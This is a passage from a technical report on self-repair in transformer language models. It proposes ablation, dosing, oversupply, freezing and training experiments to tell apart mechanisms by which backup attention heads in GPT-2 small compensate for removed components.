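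| 6. Normalisation and attention frozen in turn | Self-repair disappears | Survives frozen normalisation | Survives frozen normalisation | Survives frozen normalisation | Normalisation only |
| 7. Matched training with simulated failure | Support spreads over more components | Little change | Much stronger response | Present with or without failures | No (proposal) |

The last column covers the studies discussed so far. Tests 3, 4 and 7 are this report's proposals, as are the parts of the other tests that those studies left out.

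In a toy model, an earlier head adds $x$ units of support for "Mary", normally 10, and a later component adds $f$, which depends on the component's type. A voter always adds 10, and a cap holds the total at 12. A suppressor adds $-0.7x$. A detector adds 10 if $x$ is below 3 and nothing otherwise. A refiner adds half of $10 - x$.

| Value of $f$ | $x = 20$ | $x = 10$ (normal) | $x = 5$ | $x = 0$ | Self-repair after removal |
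|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Suppressor | −14 | −7 | −3.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Refiner | −5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

All four restore at least half of the lost 10, so the size of self-repair after a deletion says little about its cause.

### States that no text produces

Training adjusts a network only on the combinations of activations that real text produces. An ablation can create other combinations, and Rushing and Nanda warn that a model may then behave in ways that are easy to misread. For example, zero-ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small leaves the residual stream with the S-inhibition heads' signal to avoid "John" but no output from the name movers. Each condition may be ordinary on its own, but the two may rarely occur together, so training may never have shaped how later heads respond to the combination.

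Ahmad and colleagues show how far common ablations can stray. They calculate the dose that any replacement value $v$ delivers:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the component's values on a prompt and on its opposite partner, and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the prompt's own. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, so $m$ is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the neuron's signal past full inversion, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles the clean signal.

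Mean ablation is neutral on average but not for each pair. If the two activations are 2.3 and 2.2 and the mean over the reference set is 2.1, the dose on the first statement is −3. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the dose from mean ablation reached 5.1 in magnitude. For the GPT-2 name mover L9H6, the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 percent for L9H9. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements either leaves the signal roughly unchanged or roughly inverts it, with about equal probability.

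An extreme dose for one pair isn't necessarily an unnatural state, since 2.1 is an ordinary activation for the neuron in this example. But two studies that "ablate" the same component can treat it quite differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a 2026 paper by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that Ahmad and colleagues cite, found that replacing a component's value also brings in interactions with other components. On the indirect object task, these interactions grow linearly with the distance between the old and new values. The measured size of self-repair may therefore depend partly on how far the replacement moves the component's value.

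Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping interventions close to the model's ordinary states. They suggest avoiding zero ablation and using path patching, which changes what particular later components receive from the ablated one and leaves its other connections alone. By removing matched wrong sets, Gong and colleagues showed that the backups don't respond to just any disturbance, but not that they would respond in a state that real text produces.

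### Response curves for single prompts

In test 1, a researcher lowers the earlier signal in small steps and plots the later component's contribution separately for each prompt. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted describe averages over prompts, which could hide a switch on individual prompts.

Suppose a backup head's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 on each of ten prompts, when 5 percent of the signal has been removed on the first prompt, 15 percent on the second, and so on up to 95 percent on the tenth. The average contribution is 0.2 with 20 percent removed, 0.5 with 50 percent removed and 0.8 with 80 percent removed, so it looks proportional to the amount removed. But with half the signal removed, the contribution is 0 on five prompts and 1 on the other five, whereas a proportional response would be 0.5 on all ten.

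A transformer's activations are the same every time it runs on the same input, so a single prompt's curve has almost no measurement noise, and twenty doses would probably be enough. The researcher could fit a line and a step to half of the doses and check which better predicts the rest. Requiring a perfect line would be too strict. On the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines had about six times the squared error of a quadratic curve at doses left out of the fit, although the curvature was slight.

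A step would not establish that the head detects anything, because the loss of inhibition can produce one by itself. Suppose a backup head would give "Mary" a score of 10 without inhibition, the name movers lower that score by 20, and fourteen other tokens each have a score of 0. The head then gives "Mary" almost no attention in the ordinary run, 7 percent when half of the inhibition is gone, and more than 99 percent when all of it is gone.

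Intermediate components can also make a head's dose-response curve nonlinear. As the dose applied to the name movers increased, the response of the copy-suppression head L11H10 first fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues traced this to L10H7, which sits between them. When they also applied the dose to L10H7, a straight line explained 97 percent of the variance in L11H10's response, up from 41 percent.

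A straight-line response doesn't rule out a detector either. If the signal $x$ is normally 10, a component that adds $\max(0, 10 - x)$ does nothing until $x$ drops below 10, then supplies the whole shortfall. Its response is a straight line at every dose from normal to zero.

### Supplying too much of the signal

Raising $x$ above 10 would distinguish that graded detector from a suppressor or a refiner, because the detector would do nothing, whereas either of the others would push the answer down. Ahmad and colleagues tested no dose above the clean one. In GPT-2 small, test 2 would scale the name movers' outputs to one and a half times or twice their normal size and measure the backup heads' attention to "Mary".

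In the earlier example of an inhibited backup head, the name movers lowered the head's score for "Mary" from 4 to 2, which left "Mary" with 35 percent of its attention. Doubling the name movers' output would lower the score to 0 and the attention to 7 percent, whereas a backup head that only fills gaps would stay at 35 percent.

Patrawala and colleagues doubled layer outputs, and Rushing and Nanda fed the GPT-2 Medium head L21H1 three times its own output. Both experiments gave evidence of a response that counteracts an excess, but there is no such evidence for these heads.

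A suppressor and a refiner both push the answer down when the signal is oversupplied, but they differ when it is missing. At $x = 0$, the suppressor adds nothing and the refiner adds 5. On the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues feature one later neuron from each model, and all of these neurons still opposed the correct verdict at dose 0, where the upstream neurons no longer favoured either answer. They supported it only after the signal had moved some way towards its opposite. This looks more like suppression, although a refiner with a target margin smaller than the model's usual one would behave in the same way.

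A passive head may also appear to respond in only one direction, because if it already gives "Mary" just 1 percent of its attention, extra inhibition can hardly lower that. Oversupply also lengthens the stream, so normalisation shrinks everything else the head reads. For example, adding three copies of an output of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 100 lengthens the stream to about 104, and the shrinkage is about 4 percent. Freezing the normalisation would remove this effect. The researcher could also take the stronger signal from sentences where the name movers naturally write more, which would keep each head's output within its ordinary range.

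### Restoring the content by another route

Test 3 checks whether the compensating component responds to the loss of the answer or of a particular source. It removes the three name movers and then, before layer 10, adds to the stream a vector that favours "Mary" over "John" by the amount lost. If the component detects missing content, it should stop compensating, but if it depends on something only the name movers write, it should continue.

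Gong and colleagues measured a margin of 2.29 without the name movers, which had supplied 2.52 of direct support. If the researcher restored that support and the other heads kept compensating, the margin would rise to about 4.8. If the other heads instead went back to their ordinary outputs, it would return to about 2.6.

McDougall and colleagues' results suggest that most backups would keep compensating, because the signal that inhibits them is mostly outside the direction that raises the logit for "Mary". The researcher should therefore also try restoring only the rest of the name movers' output. If the backups then switched off, they would be detecting some signal in that part of the output. To test whether other heads can produce the same signal, the researcher could force the backup head L10H10 to give all of its attention to "Mary" and watch the backups in layer 11. If they switched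 off, they would be responding to the fact that some head had copied the name.

In models where two upstream neurons carry the verdict in the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that lowering both signals together moved later units more than lowering either alone. At low doses, the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. They reason that the effects of two independent connections would add up exactly, and that when they lower only one neuron's signal, the other neuron carries part of the signal. This suggests that the later units respond to what the two neurons share, although a nonlinear response could produce the same excess.

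The main weakness of test 3 is the artificial vector. If the backups don't respond to it, they may depend on one source, or the vector may be a poor copy of the normal representation of "Mary" in the stream. L10H7 would also read the added vector and suppress it, which could change what the backups in layer 11 receive. If the backups switch off, the inhibition account also predicts that, as long as the vector includes whatever inhibits them. The test can therefore rule out a content detector more easily than confirm one.

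### Sentences on which the component is already silent

In Test 4, the researcher runs the intact model on many sentences and finds those where the name movers contribute almost nothing even though a name is the right answer. The researcher matches these with similar sentences where the name movers work normally, then compares the backups' contributions on the two sets.

Suppose the backups add 0.6 on ordinary sentences and 1.7 after an ablation. If they also add about 1.7 on sentences where the ablated component is naturally silent, the response is part of the model's ordinary behaviour. That result would also show that training had a chance to reward the response, since these sentences are ordinary failures from which a model without dropout could have learned it. If the backups add only 0.6 on these sentences, they may be responding to something that only the ablation produces, or they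 may contribute independently of the ablated component, with normalisation making their contribution appear larger after the ablation.

When the name movers are silent on a sentence, the backups may be silent for the same reason. Both read the S-inhibition signal, so a weak signal would lower both contributions. An unusual sentence might also activate the backups for reasons unrelated to the name movers' silence. A researcher can check for both problems by restoring the name movers' usual output on a sentence where they are silent. If the backups then contribute less, the absence of that output had been raising their contribution. Restoring the output is still an intervention, but unlike ablation, it moves the model towards a common state.

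A detector, an inhibited backup and a refiner would all pass this test, so it mainly distinguishes a real response from an ablation artefact.

### Removing the compensator from the intact model

If a compensator does ordinary work, removing it should hurt performance even while the earlier component is running. Gong and colleagues found that removing the eight documented backups together took away 0.30 of GPT-2 small's margin. But this figure is an average, so it doesn't show what work the backups do.

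Suppose the name movers succeed on 950 of 1,000 sentences and fail on 50. Removing a detector would lower the margin by 2 on each of the 50 failures and by nothing elsewhere, an average of 0.1. Removing a voter that adds 0.1 to every sentence would give the same average. Test 5 must therefore plot the drop in margin on each sentence against how much the name movers contributed there. Removing a suppressor would raise the margin on most sentences, since its main benefit would be to reduce confident mistakes.

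Tests on ordinary text are also useful, because a head that compensates may have a job unrelated to the task. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with the eight backups and measured the change in predictions on unrelated text by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree. It was 0.09, compared with 0.24 when they removed eight random heads in place of the backups. These heads seem to do relatively little on that text, although the 0.09 combines the effects of removing the backups and the name movers.

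The damage can be misleading in both directions. Other heads may compensate for the removed compensator, making it look less useful than it is. A component can also look dormant because it contributes nothing in the intact model, even though it still responds to the earlier signal. For example, if its contribution at dose $\lambda$ is $0.5 - 0.5\lambda$, it contributes 0 at the clean dose of +1, so removing it changes nothing. But it contributes 0.05 at a dose of 0.9 and 0.5 at a dose of 0.

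The response to a small change in dose is a better test of dormancy than removal. Ahmad and colleagues say their account would fail for any compensator that has almost no connection to the signal in the clean model and activates only under ablation. They call this "genuine gating" and accept that their results do not rule it out in other settings.

### Freezing normalisation and attention

Test 6 traces how compensation reaches the output. The researcher records the normalisation divisors and attention weights from the clean run, then repeats the ablation with neither frozen at its clean values, with only the divisors frozen, with only the attention weights frozen, and with both frozen.

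Suppose self-repair is 1.0 with nothing frozen. If freezing the normalisation lowers it to 0, rescaling accounts for all of it. If freezing the attention weights lowers it to 0.2, most of it comes from heads that changed where they attend. If it stays near 1.0 in all four runs, the cause is probably MLP neurons or heads that copy different information from the same tokens.

In one version of this experiment, Rushing and Nanda froze every later component but let the normalisation respond, and found that this alone recovered a significant part of the logit. Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation and found that most of the backups' growth remained. The missing step is to freeze the backups' attention. If the name movers act on the backups by changing where the backups attend, freezing it should remove most of their gain of 1.11 in direct support.

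That result would fit a learned detector just as well as passive redistribution, because both work by changing attention weights. A finer version of the experiment would freeze only the backup's pre-softmax score for "Mary" and let the other scores change. In the earlier example of the head that splits its attention between two names, attention to "Mary" would still rise, because only the score for "John" changed. In the inhibited backup, where ablation raises the score for "Mary" from 2 to 4, freezing that score would keep the attention at 35 percent. The experiment still couldn't distinguish an inhibited backup from a detector that raised the same score.

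Freezing also creates unnatural states, because attention weights from the clean run copy from a residual stream that the ablation has changed. Freezing the normalisation would stop the entropy neurons from controlling confidence, which they learned to do in training.

Ahmad and colleagues measure a unit's total effect on the output, including its effects through later components. This leaves open whether a unit's contribution grows because the unit itself activates differently or because later components use what it writes differently. The same method could settle this by freezing all later components at their clean outputs, which would leave only the unit's direct effect and show how much of the growth comes from it.

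### Training with and without simulated failure

The last test addresses why self-repair exists. A researcher trains three groups of small transformers from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, and varies only what is dropped during training. One group trains without dropout, one with standard dropout of individual activations, and one with whole attention heads dropped at random, say with a probability of 0.1 for each head on each training sequence. The researcher then measures self-repair in all three groups with the same ablations.

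Each group needs several training runs. Suppose models trained without failures restore 30 percent of a head's direct effect, models trained with failing heads restore 60 percent, and the standard deviation between runs within a group is 10 points. With five runs per group, the 30-point difference is almost five times its standard error. A 10-point difference would be only 1.6 times its standard error, and raising that to three times would take about 18 runs per group.

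Researchers should measure how later components change when a head is removed, and compare heads with similar direct effects, because the damage alone doesn't show whether the network repaired itself. Suppose two heads each add 4 to a logit, so removing one lowers the logit by 4. Training with failures might spread the same total over eight heads that each add 1, so removing one lowers the logit by only 1. The damage would fall by three quarters with no self-repair in either case.

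Dropout may explain why neighbouring layers don't oppose each other in GPT-2 and Phi. Patrawala and colleagues point out that Phi-3 is based on Llama 2 but adds dropout. If dropout is the reason, its simulated failures would have weakened this form of correction. But these models differ in much more than dropout, including their training data. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest looking for architectural changes that reduce the opposition. If such changes lowered the loss, the opposition would look more like the result of a design constraint than an efficient mechanism.

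Even a clear difference between the groups would need careful interpretation, because models trained with failing heads have seen ablated states and the others have not. The others might recover less because they respond erratically to unfamiliar states, even if they have similar mechanisms. Repeating test 4 on both groups would help, since that test doesn't rely on ablated states. A positive result would also show only that training with failures can produce a detector, not that ordinary training produced one in models like Chinchilla.

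### What the output alone cannot separate

A researcher who could ablate or dose any component but measure only the model's final output could not distinguish voting with saturation from a graded detector. Suppose an earlier and a later component each add 10 and the total is capped at 10. The output is 10 if either component is present and 0 if neither is. Now suppose there is no cap and the later component instead adds $\max(0, 10 - x)$, where $x$ is the earlier component's contribution. The output is the same in all of these cases and at every partial dose of $x$.

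Oversupply distinguishes the two readings, because at $x = 20$ the total stays at 10 with the cap but rises to 20 with the detector. If the later component also subtracted any excess, the two outputs would match even at $x = 20$, and the researcher would have to remove that component during the oversupply to tell them apart.

Released suppression and refinement are harder to separate. A refiner that makes up half of any difference from 10 gives

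$$x + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - x) = x - \tfrac{1}{2}x + 5$$

A suppressor that cancels half of $x$ and a voter that always adds 5 would together produce the same right-hand side. The two networks have the same output at every dose of $x$, including oversupply. Only removing the later components one at a time, or recording each one's output, would show whether one component does both jobs or two components share them.
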